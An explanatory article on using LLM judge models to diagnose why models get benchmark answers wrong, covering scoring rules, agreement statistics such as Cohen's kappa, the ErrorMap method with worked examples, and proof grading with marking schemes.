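# Using an LLM judge to explain wrong benchmark answers: criteria, error summaries and failure labels

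## Benchmark scores, judge models and the measurement of agreement

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models. Most questions come with a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct and which is often only a letter or a number. A scoring program marks each of a model's outputs right or wrong, and the percentage marked right is the model's accuracy. Finding out why a model failed requires reading its wrong outputs. There may be thousands, so researchers have started to give that reading to a second language model, the judge model, which they prompt to assess what the first model wrote.

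### How an output becomes right or wrong

Suppose that three models receive this invented question: "A school buys 24 boxes of pencils, with 15 pencils in each box. It gives away 6 full boxes. How many pencils does it have left? Finish with the number alone, in digits." The correct answer is 270, because 18 boxes remain and 18 × 15 = 270. The models answer as follows.

| Working | Final line | What went wrong |
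|---|---|---|
| 24 × 15 = 360; 360 − 6 = 354 | 354 | The model misread the question and took away 6 pencils instead of 6 boxes |
| 24 − 6 = 18; 18 × 15 = 180 + 80 = 260 | 260 | The plan is right, but 18 × 5 is 90, not 80 |
| 24 − 6 = 18; 18 × 15 = 180 + 90 | two hundred and seventy | The result is right, but the question asked for digits |

Exact match, the simplest scoring rule, compares two strings of characters, and it rejects all three answers to the pencil question, so each scores zero. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also has looser rules, which UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes. One checks only that the output ends with the reference answer, another uses a search pattern to extract the answer from the surrounding text, and another compares mathematical expressions by value. None of these would accept "two hundred and seventy". UK AISI's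 *Scoring Policy* counts an output without the required pattern as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator, exactly like a wrong number.

Multiple choice avoids the formatting problem, since the program only has to compare letters, but a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option successor where guessing gives 10%. So a correct letter can have several causes too, and some of them have little to do with the subject of the question.

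Benchmarks for programming tasks usually run the model's code against tests. A failed test shows an input on which the code misbehaves, but not whether the model misunderstood the task or made a slip in one line.

The remaining option is a judge model. By default, UK AISI's Inspect has the judge finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a search pattern extracts the letter. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models investigate cyberattacks, illustrates why a judge is useful. It describes models that gave an email address beginning with "user1" where the reference answer was the bare user name, or put a correct address in a sentence. A manual review of 163 of its judge's verdicts found no mistakes. A judge of this kind would probably accept "two hundred and seventy", and the pencil score would rise from 0 out of 3 to 1 out of 3 although no model had changed.

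Whichever rule the benchmark uses, the final percentage leaves out the last column of the table, which is the useful one for anybody who wants to improve a model. A calculator would help the model that answered 260 but not the one that answered 354, and the remaining model might need only a clearer instruction about format. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) start from this complaint in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, and add that the benchmark itself may be at fault when a question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong.

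### Three tasks for a judge model

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" covers three rather different jobs, and evidence about one of them often gets cited in support of another.

One task for an LLM judge is to decide whether an answer is correct. When the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge mostly has to compare the two, for example 354 with 270. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching and find it easy even for small models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion, scored 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without the reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same weakness, citing earlier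 work in which judges without a reference tended to mark wrong answers as correct. It also warns that any gaps in a reference carry over to the judgments based on it.

Another job is to say which of two answers is better. Developers use such preferences to rank chat models and to train them.

To diagnose a failure, a judge has to explain it, for example by stating that the model that answered 354 treated boxes as pencils. The reference answer is much less help with this than with grading, because "270" doesn't show what the mistake was. A judge can reject 354 every time without being able to say anything true about the cause. A judge that guesses the verdict will also often be right, because there are only two options, but there are many plausible explanations for a wrong calculation.

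Most of the direct evidence that a judge can reach a correct verdict for flawed reasons comes from studies of preferences. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers for which people had recorded both a preference and their reasons. They found that even state-of-the-art models gave a flawed critique for 20–30% of their correct preferences, and a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters did so for 44%. When models solved mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The researchers attribute the difference to chance, since a model can easily pick the better of two answers by accident but is unlikely to reach a number like 270 that way. If they are right, flawed reasoning should be as much of a problem for right-or-wrong verdicts, which also have only two options.

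*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two judge models make the same choice as a human expert but differ in how well their reasons match the expert's. A user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 (read as characters). The expert preferred the second of two responses and gave four reasons, including that the first response never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 recovered three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini recovered none, and instead cited as strengths the emoji, the clear labels and the response's statement that it was under 100 characters. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy in their choices, but o3-mini's score for matching human reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of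 the human reasons. That figure probably understates their performance slightly, since a judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that the expert did not write down.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by planting a known error in one answer of each pair. On a hard subset, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples are small, and the interval around the 44% figure runs from 11% to 78%, so the ranking of judges deserves little weight. The judges in all these experiments are a year or more old. Current models may well explain better, but confirming that requires measuring their explanations, not just their verdicts.

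Measuring the quality of a judge's critiques is awkward because a person or another model, called a meta-judge, must then judge the judge. *Reward Modeling* tested meta-judges on a small set of 49 critiques. When asked outright whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's core points with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. Answer matching shows the same pattern, but benchmarks supply reference answers and hardly ever supply reference explanations.

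### Error analysis by hand

People were explaining model failures long before they asked models to do it, and the automated methods follow the manual routine fairly closely. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe that routine for engineers in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. In the first step, open coding, a person who knows the subject reads traces, the records of what the model received and produced, and writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong. They advise beginners to note the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake can cause later ones. In the second step, axial coding, the reader groups similar notes into categories and counts them. The reader repeats the process with new traces until they reveal no new kinds of failure and no longer change the existing ones, a point researchers call saturation. Husain and Shankar recommend annotating at least 30 traces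 by hand before any software makes suggestions, and consider a varied pool of about 100 a reasonable size.

For the pencil question, the notes might be "subtracted pencils, not boxes", "18 × 5 = 80" and "number in words". After a few hundred more failures, the first note might belong to a category called "misread question", along with notes on questions that aren't about pencils.

The vocabulary comes from grounded theory, a social research method that builds categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of why models do worse on text presented as an image, adds constant comparison between the two kinds of coding. In this step, the analyst checks each new case against the existing categories and revises them. The process was partly automated. GPT-5.2 did the open coding and constant comparison, human annotators reviewed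 every change it proposed, and a human expert did the final grouping.

Some researchers still classify failures without using a model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts 705 user reports of failures in open-source models. Its researchers coded the reports by hand, partly because new kinds of failure are often absent from a model's training data. Two annotators independently coded a random fifth of the reports, the team grouped the codes and tested them on unseen reports until saturation, and then two annotators labelled every report. This is a lot of work for 705 reports, which makes a judge model appealing. The judge writes an error summary and shortens it to an error label, and another prompt sorts the labels into failure categories.

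A second annotator is used because careful people disagree about why an answer is wrong. Anyone who claims that a judge model can replace human annotators needs to measure how much two raters agree.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters choose the same category. Its weakness is that raters who favour the same common category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

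κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned categories at random but at their own usual rates. p_e is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each category and adding up the products. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

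Suppose a person and a judge model each sort 100 wrong answers into reasoning errors and format errors.

| | Judge: reasoning | Judge: format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: reasoning | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Person: format | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 92 of 100 answers, so p_o = 0.92. Chance agreement is p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Then κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The low value reflects a real weakness in the judge, which caught only two of the six format errors that the person found. A program that labeled every answer "reasoning error" without reading any would agree with the person 94% of the time, more often than the judge does, but its κ would be 0.

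When the categories are balanced, with 46 answers in each agreeing cell and 4 in each of the others, agreement is still 92%, but p_e falls to 0.5 and κ rises to 0.84. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a similar example from medical statistics, where two tables both have 85% agreement but κ values of 0.70 and 0.32. Another of their tables has 90% agreement and a κ of −0.05. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low κ in 1990.

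Researchers differ on how to handle this problem. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that when one label dominates, κ can drop sharply even though the judges largely agree on the hard cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for that reason and reports alternatives, including PABAK, a version adjusted for prevalence and bias that equals 2p_o − 1 for two categories. In the table above, PABAK is 0.84 for the judge but 0.88 for the program that reads nothing. No single statistic is reliable here, and the counts in the table are more informative than any of them.

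Even comparing κ with raw agreement needs care. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that the best had raw agreement of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, and they think balanced labels raise it. Under the formula for κ, however, balanced labels lower chance agreement. If people's labels split evenly between first answer, second answer and tie, p_e is one third, and raw agreement of 0.849 should give a κ of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out.

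Correcting for chance agreement can still greatly lower the scores for failure categories. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), researchers sorted the mistakes of a model that labels interview excerpts and similar text. In the first round they agreed 68.2% of the time, but their average κ was 0.11. After several meetings to settle what the categories meant, they reached 96.9% and 0.91. The later figures show that people can learn to apply a shared scheme, but they no longer measure whether independent readers see the same fault.

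Models can do well once such a scheme exists. For example, Cemri and colleagues worked with expert annotators to build MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of cooperating models fail, from 150 traces. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives a κ of 0.88 for that expert work, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77 for MAST's model annotator, measured against the experts.

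κ is meaningful only if both raters choose labels from the same list. If one writes "subtracted pencils, not boxes" and the other writes "confused the units", a program that compares the wording will record a disagreement, even though both describe the same mistake. κ also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish reliability, the agreement of raters with each other, from validity, the agreement of a rater with a gold standard. Two judge models that both attributed the answer 354 to careless arithmetic would be wrong despite agreeing perfectly.

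## ErrorMap: checking a wrong answer against a list of criteria

The first stage of ErrorMap, the method from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, automates open coding. A judge model reads one wrong answer at a time and writes down what went wrong. It first lists what a correct answer to the question needs, then compares the wrong answer with each item on the list, and only then names a mistake.

The judge in all the published experiments was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each wrong answer takes one call to the judge. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues needed about 7,200 calls to analyse and sort roughly 7,000 wrong answers. Most of the calls could run in parallel, so the job took about three hours.

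### What the judge receives

ErrorMap reuses the results of a benchmark run, ideally one in which several models answered the same questions. The judge's prompt contains the question and the wrong answer in full. It also contains the reference answer, if the benchmark has one, and up to three answers from other models that the benchmark marked correct.

Those correct answers serve as reference solutions, which help most when the reference answer gives only the final result or is missing. For the pencil question, the judge can see from three other models' working that 24 − 6 = 18 and 18 × 15 = 270, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

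On benchmarks that give partial scores, ErrorMap treats an answer as wrong if it scores below about 70% of the maximum (the paper prints "0.7%", which must be a typo). The researchers prefer a cut-off that is too high to one that is too low, because a low one misses genuine errors, while the judge should filter out most of the good answers that a high one includes. This only works if the judge readily reports when it finds no error.

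### From criteria to a label

The judge completes the analysis in a single response. It first extracts the criteria from the correct answers. For each criterion, it then records whether the wrong answer contains that step and rates the step as correct, partially correct, incorrect, or null if it is missing. It adds a quotation from the wrong answer as evidence, and a comment if there is anything else to note. For the pencil answer that ended in 260, the completed form might look like this:

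| Criterion | Present | Quality | Evidence | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the 6 boxes from the 24 | Yes | Correct | "24 − 6 = 18" | |
| Multiply the remaining boxes by 15 | Yes | Partially correct | "18 × 15 = 180 + 80 = 260" | 18 × 5 is 90, not 80 |
| Finish with the number in digits | Yes | Correct | "260" | |

The quotation is the most useful field for checking the judge, because a text search will show whether the quoted words are in the answer.

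The judge then has to identify the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarize it, and give it a short label, which the prompt calls a title. In this example, the summary might be that the model split the multiplication correctly but calculated 18 × 5 as 80, and the label might be "Multiplication slip".

The researchers want the summary to describe a weakness in the model's thinking rather than in its "technical execution". They also tell the judge to avoid labels like "Wrong multiple choice selection" and to look for the mistake behind the choice. This makes sense for multiple choice, where saying that the model picked the wrong letter only restates the failure. It works badly when execution is the only problem. The answer "two hundred and seventy" contains no flaw in reasoning, so a judge that followed the instruction closely would have to make one up. The final taxonomy includes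 the category "Output Formatting Error", which shows that the judge doesn't always follow the instruction.

The prompt lets the judge skip describing a specific error in two cases. If the judge finds no error, it leaves the summary and the label empty. If it finds the whole solution wrong, it writes "whole solution incorrect" in both, which gives the next stage very little information. The first case matters more because it is the judge's only chance in this stage to signal that the mistake is in the benchmark rather than in the model's answer.

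Judges may use this option less often than they should, because the prompt introduces the answer as one that "was labeled incorrect", and judges tend to lean towards a verdict they have already been given. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that could inspect files, run code and query databases to check another model's work. They added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. This overturned up to 40% of the judge's previously correct verdicts. All four judges, including gpt-oss-120b, lost some correct verdicts on every dataset. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success.

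ErrorMap's wording is a milder cue than a confident expert's opinion, and it is accurate for most of the answers. But when the benchmark has marked a good answer wrong, the wording biases the judge toward finding fault with it.

The label is the only part of the judge's output that goes on to the next stage, where a model sorts labels into categories. The criteria and the summary remain available to anyone who opens an individual case. A false statement in the summary therefore doesn't affect the category counts if the label is sound, but a vague label can affect them.

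### Why the judge stops at the first major error

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask for the first major error because an early mistake often leads to later ones, which is also the reason Husain and Shankar give human annotators. If a model subtracts 6 from 24, gets 17 and then calculates 17 × 15 = 255, the second result is wrong only because the first is, so counting both would count the same mistake twice.

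However, the instruction requires the error to be the first one and to have led to the wrong answer. A wrong answer can contain an early, harmless flaw and a later one that caused the failure, and the prompt doesn't specify which the judge should choose. A harmless flaw arguably isn't "major", but the judge would have to work out its consequences to know that.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) left out the second condition when they annotated physics solutions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Their annotators recorded the first false step whether or not it affected the result, because deciding which step was responsible would have required "a second and less reliable judgement".

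Even the first condition proved difficult. In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step where the first error occurred. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64%. The annotators also chose a type for each error, but about three quarters of their choices fell into two categories, and the researchers abandoned that part of the scheme. ErrorMap's judge has to give the error's location, cause and name in one pass.

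### Three solutions found, one reported

In one of ErrorMap's published examples, one of the two conditions is met without the other. The problem, from the Omni-MATH set of competition problems, is to find the positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite set a as the largest number and c as the smallest, tried a = 12, 11 and 10, and found the solution (10, 10, 1). Its text also includes the other two orders, (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10), but the box at the end contains only (1, 10, 10).

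The judge's criteria included these four.

| Criterion, shortened | Judge's rating | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examine every feasible value of a | Partially correct | The search stops at 10 and leaves out 9 and below |
| Find the solution for a = 10 | Correct | The answer finds it |
| List every order of the solution | Partially correct | The answer recognises the orders but boxes only one |
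| Conclude that there are no other solutions | Incorrect | The answer never states this |

The incomplete search comes before the incomplete box, so a judge that took the earliest flaw would blame the search. To check whether the search mattered, we can first narrow the possible values of a. Since a is the largest of the three numbers, 3a³ must be at least 2001, so a³ must be at least 667. This rules out 8 and below, because 8³ is 512. It can't be 13 or above either, because 13³ is 2197, so a must be 9, 10, 11 or 12. For each of these values, b can't be larger than a, and b³ must be at least half of 2001 − a³, because b is at least as large as c.

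| a | 2001 − a³ | Possible b | Left for c³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 273 | 6 | 57, not a cube |
| 11 | 670 | 8 or 7 | 158 or 327, neither a cube |
| 10 | 1001 | 10, 9 or 8 | 1, which is 1³; or 272 or 489, neither a cube |
| 9 | 1272 | 9 | 543, not a cube |

The first flaw in the text, the skipped case a = 9, did not cause the failure, because that case has no solution. The answer was wrong because triples were missing from the box. If the model had put all three there, a benchmark that checks the final answer would have marked it right, even with the search incomplete.

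The judge noticed the box, but its summary also lists the missing argument that no other solutions exist, without distinguishing which fault lost the mark. The summary states that the answer was "ignoring the other two permutations", although the judge had already commented that the answer recognised them. For a = 10, the model went straight to b = 10 without trying 9 or 8. This gap was also harmless, but the judge missed it and rated the criterion correct.

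The label is "Incomplete solution set". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues publish the case as an example of a missing required element, which fairly describes the boxed answer. But the label alone suggests that the model failed to find all the solutions, so a developer who saw nothing else would probably try to improve the model's search. The model had found every solution but left two thirds of them out when it wrote up its answer.

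### An option that the judge overlooked

In another published example, the judge makes a plain factual error. The MMLU-Pro question quotes a 1931 speech in which Stalin lists the foreign powers that had beaten Russia because of its backwardness. It asks which of ten later Soviet foreign policy decisions the "continual beatings" most directly support. The reference answer is J, the creation of the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 chose G, the launch of Sputnik.

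DeepSeek-V3 discussed all ten options. Under option J, it described the Warsaw Pact as a military alliance to counter NATO that asserted Soviet strength, but rejected it as "not directly tied to the theme of backwardness". But the judge, in its evidence for the criterion about choosing the Warsaw Pact, wrote that the model "never mentions the Warsaw Pact". It took this supposed omission as a sign that the model had missed the security implications of the passage.

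A text search for "Warsaw Pact" would have caught the mistake. ErrorMap's evidence field is meant to hold a quotation, but the judge has nothing to quote when it reports that something is absent, so it filled the field with its own claim. In the same analysis, the judge also slightly misquoted DeepSeek-V3 on Sputnik, writing "directly addresses" instead of "directly addressing". This change is harmless, but a strict text match would reject the quotation, so a checking program would need to allow small differences.

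The final diagnosis doesn't depend on the false claim. According to the summary, DeepSeek-V3 read a passage about the need for collective military security as a call for technological prestige. The label is "Misinterpretation of Historical Context Leading to Wrong Policy Choice". Both are plausible, but they leave out a more specific error: the question is about the beatings, and the model tested almost every option against the word "backwardness" instead. On that reading, the model considered the right option but rejected it by the wrong standard, which would call for a different remedy than if it had overlooked the option.

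The judge seems to have worked out its criteria backwards from the reference answer. The only reference in the published input is the letter J, but the judge required a decision that "provides collective security against external powers" and the exclusion of anything that does not create a defensive alliance. Stalin was speaking to industrial managers about catching up, and the passage does not mention allies. The question's author may well have had the same reasons in mind, but the judge had no way to confirm that, and an answer that reached J by different reasoning might have failed half of the criteria.

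Another summary in the paper fails a simple numerical check. According to the judge, a model counted 166 regions of space instead of 48 because it wrongly assumed that nine planes were in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no special coincidences occur. In general position, n planes divide space into 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 regions, which for nine planes is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130. The wrong assumption therefore can't explain 166 by itself. Either the model also got the formula or the arithmetic wrong, or the judge misreported the number.

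### Can other models' correct answers serve as references?

A worked solution ought to help with this, because the judge no longer has to guess why the reference answer is right. *Cliff* (2026) provides decent evidence that it does. It describes a training method in which a teacher model locates the first mistake in a solution. A correct reference solution made the teacher better at both judging solutions and locating the mistake, while an incorrect one made it worse at both. With verified references, the teacher judged more than 90% of solutions correctly, and its location for the first mistake was off by about three sentences on average.

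The same holds for marking physics answers, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). When GPT-5.2 received the official solution, its average marking error fell from 0.131 to 0.083 of the available marks, and the other models improved too. When given a deliberately false solution, every model marked less accurately than with no solution, because the judges deferred to the solution without checking the physics.

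ErrorMap's reference solutions are useful only if their reasoning is sound, but usually only their final answers have been checked. Yeadon and colleagues provide the most recent figures on the errors this misses. They collected solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. A judge that extracts its criteria from one of these solutions could turn the faulty step into a criterion.

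The share can be much higher on some questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested models on 32 mathematics questions for which all of a baseline model's correct answers had come from invalid reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also came from invalid reasoning. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates can't be generalized to a typical benchmark, but ErrorMap will be used on some questions like them. When nearly every model fails a question, ErrorMap has few correct answers to choose from, and those are the most likely to be correct by luck.

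A correct solution can be of little help in finding the error in a wrong answer if the two use different methods. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o had great difficulty locating the first error in a student's work even when they had the official solution. A corrected version of the student's own solution helped much more, because its steps lined up with the student's. Those models are old, and current ones probably need less help. Still, using three correct answers from different models at least raises the chance that one shares the wrong answer's method. A more careful version of ErrorMap could pick the correct answers whose methods are closest to the wrong answer's.

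References also determine what counts as an error. In another of ErrorMap's examples, the question was "what does tasmar contain", and GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone and explained what the drug is for. The reference lists tolcapone and 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides. The judge therefore made listing all the inactive ingredients a criterion and labelled the answer "Omission of Required Ingredient List". That label is correct according to the reference, but many people who ask the question would have been satisfied with the answer.

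### The 91% acceptance rate

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the accuracy of this stage with a meta-judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They gave it the judge's full input and the judge's analysis, and it assessed whether the analysis correctly explained the error. It accepted 89% of the analyses for the general taxonomy, 90% for a comparison of two Gemini models and 94% for MMLU-Pro, an average of about 91%.

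The researchers report this figure as accuracy. They note that the meta-judge has a much simpler task than the judge, since it only answers yes or no. They offer this as a reason to trust the meta-judge, but it also makes a high score more likely.

Several different analyses of the same answer can all be acceptable. In the cubes example, a meta-judge could reasonably accept "Incomplete solution set", "Incomplete search" or "Missing proof of uniqueness", because each names a real defect. A second judge that hadn't seen the first analysis would agree with it only if it happened to pick the same defect. Acceptance therefore shows that a diagnosis is defensible, but not that other judges would reach it independently.

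A reader who has seen a proposed explanation also no longer judges independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this effect in people labelling text on subjective questions. All five annotators agreed in 8% of cases without assistance, and in 38% when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels.

Models behave similarly. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which errors from a fixed list were present in a failed piece of work. The model marked more errors when a note asserted that an error was present. The effect was largest when the note came from a supposed domain expert and smallest, though still substantial, when it came from an earlier judge model, the position ErrorMap's judge occupies.

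The most relevant evidence comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). *Beyond Consensus* had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. This is close to the task of ErrorMap's meta-judge, which must decide whether an explanation of what is wrong with a piece of work is right. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Accepting invalid feedback barely lowered the models' overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

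A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the 91%. Let g be the share of ErrorMap's analyses that are sound, and suppose that the meta-judge accepts 96% of sound analyses and 75% of unsound ones. Then

0.96g + 0.75(1 − g) = 0.91

which gives g ≈ 0.76. If the meta-judge instead rejected every unsound analysis, the same 91% would imply g ≈ 0.95. Nobody should take 76% as an estimate, since the rates come from other models and another task. But the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish between one bad analysis in twenty and one in four.

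The researchers could settle much of this by giving the meta-judge some analyses with a deliberately wrong cause and counting how many it rejects. They ran a similar test for the later sorting stage, where the meta-judge had to choose between the assigned category and a random one. They made no such comparison for the 91% figure, and a meta-judge that accepted every analysis would have scored 100%.

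### What happens when the prompt changes

The other test comes closer to independent agreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt, ran the analysis again and compared the new labels with the originals. Since the judge words its labels freely, they couldn't just count matches. They used a small language model to turn each label into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

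similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the labels have little in common. The average was 0.53, which the paper reports as 53%, but this is an average similarity, not the share of cases in which the judge agreed with itself. "Missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" scored only 0.21, although they could easily describe the same fault. Two labels that share most of their words but name different mistakes would presumably score too high.

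The researchers therefore read 100 pairs themselves. In 45, the labels shared an underlying concept and one wording was part of the other. In another 30, they differed only in how specific they were. In the remaining 25, the judge had named a different error.

These 100 pairs are more informative than either average. Both diagnoses in each pair came from the same judge model, for the same question and wrong answer. Only the wording of the instructions differed, yet the diagnosis changed in a quarter of the pairs. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 35%. Two different judge models would probably disagree more often, because they wouldn't miss the same things.

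This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 91%. If every wrong answer had exactly one correct diagnosis, each of the 25 conflicting pairs would contain at least one wrong label. At least 25 of the 200 labels would then be wrong, so average accuracy could be no higher than 87.5%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the more natural explanation is that many wrong answers have several acceptable diagnoses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the conflicts to the "soft nature of errors". In their example, a model states that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, when in fact tRNA does. This could be a factual error or a confusion about the roles of molecules.

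If that is right, the counts could shift with the wording of the prompt even if most of the individual labels are defensible. When both descriptions fit, one version of the prompt might lead the judge to choose "factual error" and another "conceptual confusion". Anyone who compares two models by their error labels should at least use the same prompt and judge for both.

### Answers that show no reasoning

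Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to analyse the mistakes of language models is somewhat circular. They argue that checking and comparing are generally easier than producing an answer, but concede that this may not always hold. It didn't hold in the Stalin example, where the judge missed a paragraph it had been given.

The ErrorMap paper also notes that a model's written output is only partial evidence of what happened inside the model. ErrorMap therefore needs answers that include an explanation. The paper leaves out many classification and extraction tasks because their outputs are often just labels.

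The pencil question shows the difficulty. If the only output is "354", a judge can make a good guess at the cause, because 354 is 360 − 6 and few other mistakes would produce it. If the only output is "260", the model may have taken 18 × 5 to be 80, or it may have correctly worked out 270 and written it down wrong. The judge could fill in every field of the form for either explanation, with no working to check it against.

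## Proof graders: does a marking scheme drawn from a reference solution help?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues never ran ErrorMap's judge without the list of criteria, so their results can't show whether the list improves the diagnosis. Research on grading mathematical proofs comes closer to answering this. Many competition problems require a proof instead of a number, and experts grade each proof from 0 to 7. Several research groups have had models grade the same proofs with and without a marking scheme, which is a list of steps with points attached. When a model writes such a scheme from a reference solution, the task is much like the one ErrorMap's judge performs when it extracts criteria from correct answers.

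### Two ways to build a scheme

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, start from a pool of reference solutions that people posted on a forum. Their system then makes five kinds of call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Group the reference solutions by their main steps, the two to five ideas that open up the problem.
2. Find the group whose main steps best match those of the proof to be graded.
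3. Break that group's solution into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. Divide seven points among the main steps, with deductions for missing sub-steps.
5. Grade the proof against the scheme, looking for errors and for contradictions with the reference solution.

The researchers tested RefGrader on two sets of proofs. The first came from MathArena, a site where human judges grade models' solutions to recent competitions. It had 385 solutions by 12 models, from which the researchers dropped most of those graded zero. The second had 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators graded these from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

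Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme has checkpoints worth seven points in total, a list of remarks that earn nothing, and deductions. One published scheme is for proving that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. A proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument about zero coefficients, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that this rules out a full set of distinct real roots. Experts then used the schemes to grade 435 proofs of 145 problems. The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five grades from OpenAI's o3.

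### Grades with and without a scheme

The table gives the average distance, in points, between the model's grade and the human grade. The last four rows come from Ma and colleagues and show single grades.

| Judge and proofs | No reference | Reference only | Scheme only | Reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefGrader, MathArena | 2.32 | 2.27 | not tested | 1.49 |
| RefGrader, shortlist | 1.76 | 1.58 | not tested | 1.26 |
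| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme reduced the error in every row, usually by more than the reference solution did. On MathArena, a program that gave every proof the same mid-range grade would be off by about 1.87 points, which is a smaller error than the model made without a scheme, whether or not it had a reference solution.

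Mahdavi and colleagues found that the model could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones without help. It struggled with partial credit and almost never gave a grade below 3. Averaging several of its grades brought no consistent gain, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement. The instructions might explain some of it, because the prompt used with the scheme also includes an instruction to trace how each error affects later steps, which the reference-only prompt lacks.

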